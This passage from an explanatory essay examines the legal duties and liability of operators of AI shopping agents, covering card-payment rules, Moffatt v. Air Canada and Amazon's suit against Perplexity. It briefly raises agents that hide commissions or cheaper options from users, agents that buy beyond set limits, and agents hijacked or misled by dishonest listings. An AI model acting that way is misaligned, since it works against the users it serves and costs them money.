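Premise 1 doesn't cover everyone who helps a customer. A shoe salesperson on commission works for the shop, and most customers know it. Walmart's assistant Sparky is in a similar position when it takes over a basket. An operator's duties should therefore depend on what it tells its users. If it promises an agent that works for the user, it has taken on the role of a buyer's representative and can't fairly claim to be a salesperson when it stands to earn a commission.

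A common objection to premise 2 is that software isn't a legal person. It can't own money, so a court can't make it pay damages, and the *Restatement* says that a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense. This is a good reason to place the duties on the operator rather than drop them, since companies are already responsible for work that they do through machines.

Unlike a human buyer, an operator may serve millions of users, including both sides of the same sale. A person who represented both the buyer and the seller of a car would need consent from both. An operator could meet the duty of confidentiality by keeping the two agents' information separate, but it is harder to say what loyalty to both users would require when one's gain is the other's loss.

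One objection to premise 3 is that users accept the operator's terms, which may say that the operator earns commissions. Under the *Restatement*, a principal can consent to a conflict of interest, but the agent must act in good faith and disclose the facts that matter. A general clause that few users read doesn't disclose the $400 they are about to lose. A notice beside the recommendation would be a much better basis for consent.

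The other objection is that free services need revenue. If a duty of loyalty drove them out of business, people who can't afford a subscription would lose the most. But the duty would forbid only commissions the user hasn't agreed to, so an operator could still charge every seller the same rate, rank products without regard to payment, and tell the user about the arrangement. Some operators would earn less this way, which a company with large profits elsewhere, such as Meta, could afford more easily than a small rival.

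The argument is therefore strongest for operators that present their agents as working for the user. Confidentiality would be the easiest duty to enforce, since anyone with the log can check whether the agent revealed its user's limit. It would be harder to judge whether an agent took enough care, since models in Microsoft's bargaining test often followed a reasonable procedure and still got a poor price.

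### Who bears the loss today

Under existing law, liability depends mainly on whether the user authorized the payment. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, lets electronic agents form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. A user therefore usually can't cancel a purchase merely because they never saw it.

| What happened | Who usually bears the loss |
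|---|---|
| A thief pays with stolen card details | The bank or card issuer, apart from a small amount |
| The agent buys outside the limits the user set | Unsettled, and may depend on which company skipped a check |
| The agent makes a poor purchase within the limits | The user, unless the seller gives a refund |
| A seller lies about the product | The seller, if the user can find it and prove the lie |
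| The operator hides a commission | The user, unless a court or regulator steps in |
| A shop's own chatbot gives false information | The shop |

US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use to $50. For debit cards and bank transfers, the limit rises to $500 if the customer reports a lost or stolen card late, and a long enough delay can remove the limit. But the rules on bank transfers generally don't treat a payment as unauthorized if the customer gave the card or password to the person who made it. Congress wrote this exception with people in mind, and it is unclear how it applies to a hijacked agent that holds its user's card details.

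The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires banks to refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to cover up to €50 of the loss if someone stole or misused the card, and more if the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Under the directive, a bank's record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorized the payment. A signed mandate would be stronger evidence, particularly if the customer approved the exact purchase.

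These rules give little protection to a user whose agent paid $900 within a $1,000 limit, because the user allowed it to spend that much. Fake shops are a partial exception, because US credit card customers can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived, even if they authorized the payment.

Rules against unfair practices concern how the seller or operator obtained the sale. The US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices, including omissions that would mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. It also prohibits practices that cause substantial injury if consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury and no benefit outweighs it. An operator that hides a commission and a cheaper flight could break either rule. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading conduct that would change an average consumer's decision. These rules apply less clearly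 to a listing that misleads only the agent, though a regulator could argue that the agent's recommendation passes the deception on to the consumer.

EU law deals more directly with pre-ticked extras. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, buyers are entitled to a refund for any extra that a shop added through a box they had to untick. This applies whether a person or an agent overlooked the box.

### The Air Canada ruling

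A company can't avoid liability by blaming its chatbot, at least according to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death in November 2022. Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page linked in the same answer said the airline didn't grant the reduction after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

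Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that the airline couldn't expect customers to check one part of its site against another.

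The damages came to C$650.88, the difference between the C$1,630.36 that Moffatt paid and the C$979.48 that the flights would have cost at the reduced fare. This calculation is close to the definition of user loss because it compares what the customer paid with what they would have paid if they had been given accurate information. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The Air Canada decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerns a seller's own chatbot. A user could make a similar claim against the operator of a shopping agent that wrongly described a $900 flight as the best deal. The operator might reply that a dishonest listing had misled the agent despite reasonable precautions, a defense that wasn't available to Air Canada. The operator could also rely on its terms, as Air Canada tried to do. But Air Canada never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant terms, so the tribunal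 didn't decide how far a clear disclaimer would protect a company.

The UK Competition and Markets Authority's March 2026 guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, likewise tells businesses that they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal, even if another company designed or supplied it (Taylor Wessing, 2026). The guidance isn't legally binding (RPC, *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*), but the authority can enforce the consumer law behind it with fines of up to 10% of a company's annual global turnover (Lewis Silkin, *Agentic AI and consumer law*, 2026).

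Under the guidance, businesses should train, test and monitor their agents and correct problems promptly. An operator would have trouble meeting that standard if it ignored published evidence that its agent hides commissions.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity raises the question of whether the user or the agent's maker is accessing a shop's site when an agent visits it. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent that can buy things on Amazon for its user. In March 2026, a court temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's site, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026). In August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to win its claim that Perplexity's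 tool broke computer hacking laws by accessing Amazon's servers. Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026) explains that, on the court's reasoning, the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent.

The court left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so Perplexity's agent can keep shopping on Amazon for now. The ruling settled only the temporary ban. Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026) reported in August that the underlying lawsuit continues.

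The ruling helps users who want an agent that doesn't belong to the shop. But if the agent's visit counts as the user's visit, sellers and operators may argue that its purchases are the user's too, and that the user should pay for its mistakes. That doesn't follow from the ruling, which concerns access to a computer. A person who sends a broker to an auction is responsible to the auctioneer for the winning bid, but can still sue the broker for taking a secret commission from the seller.
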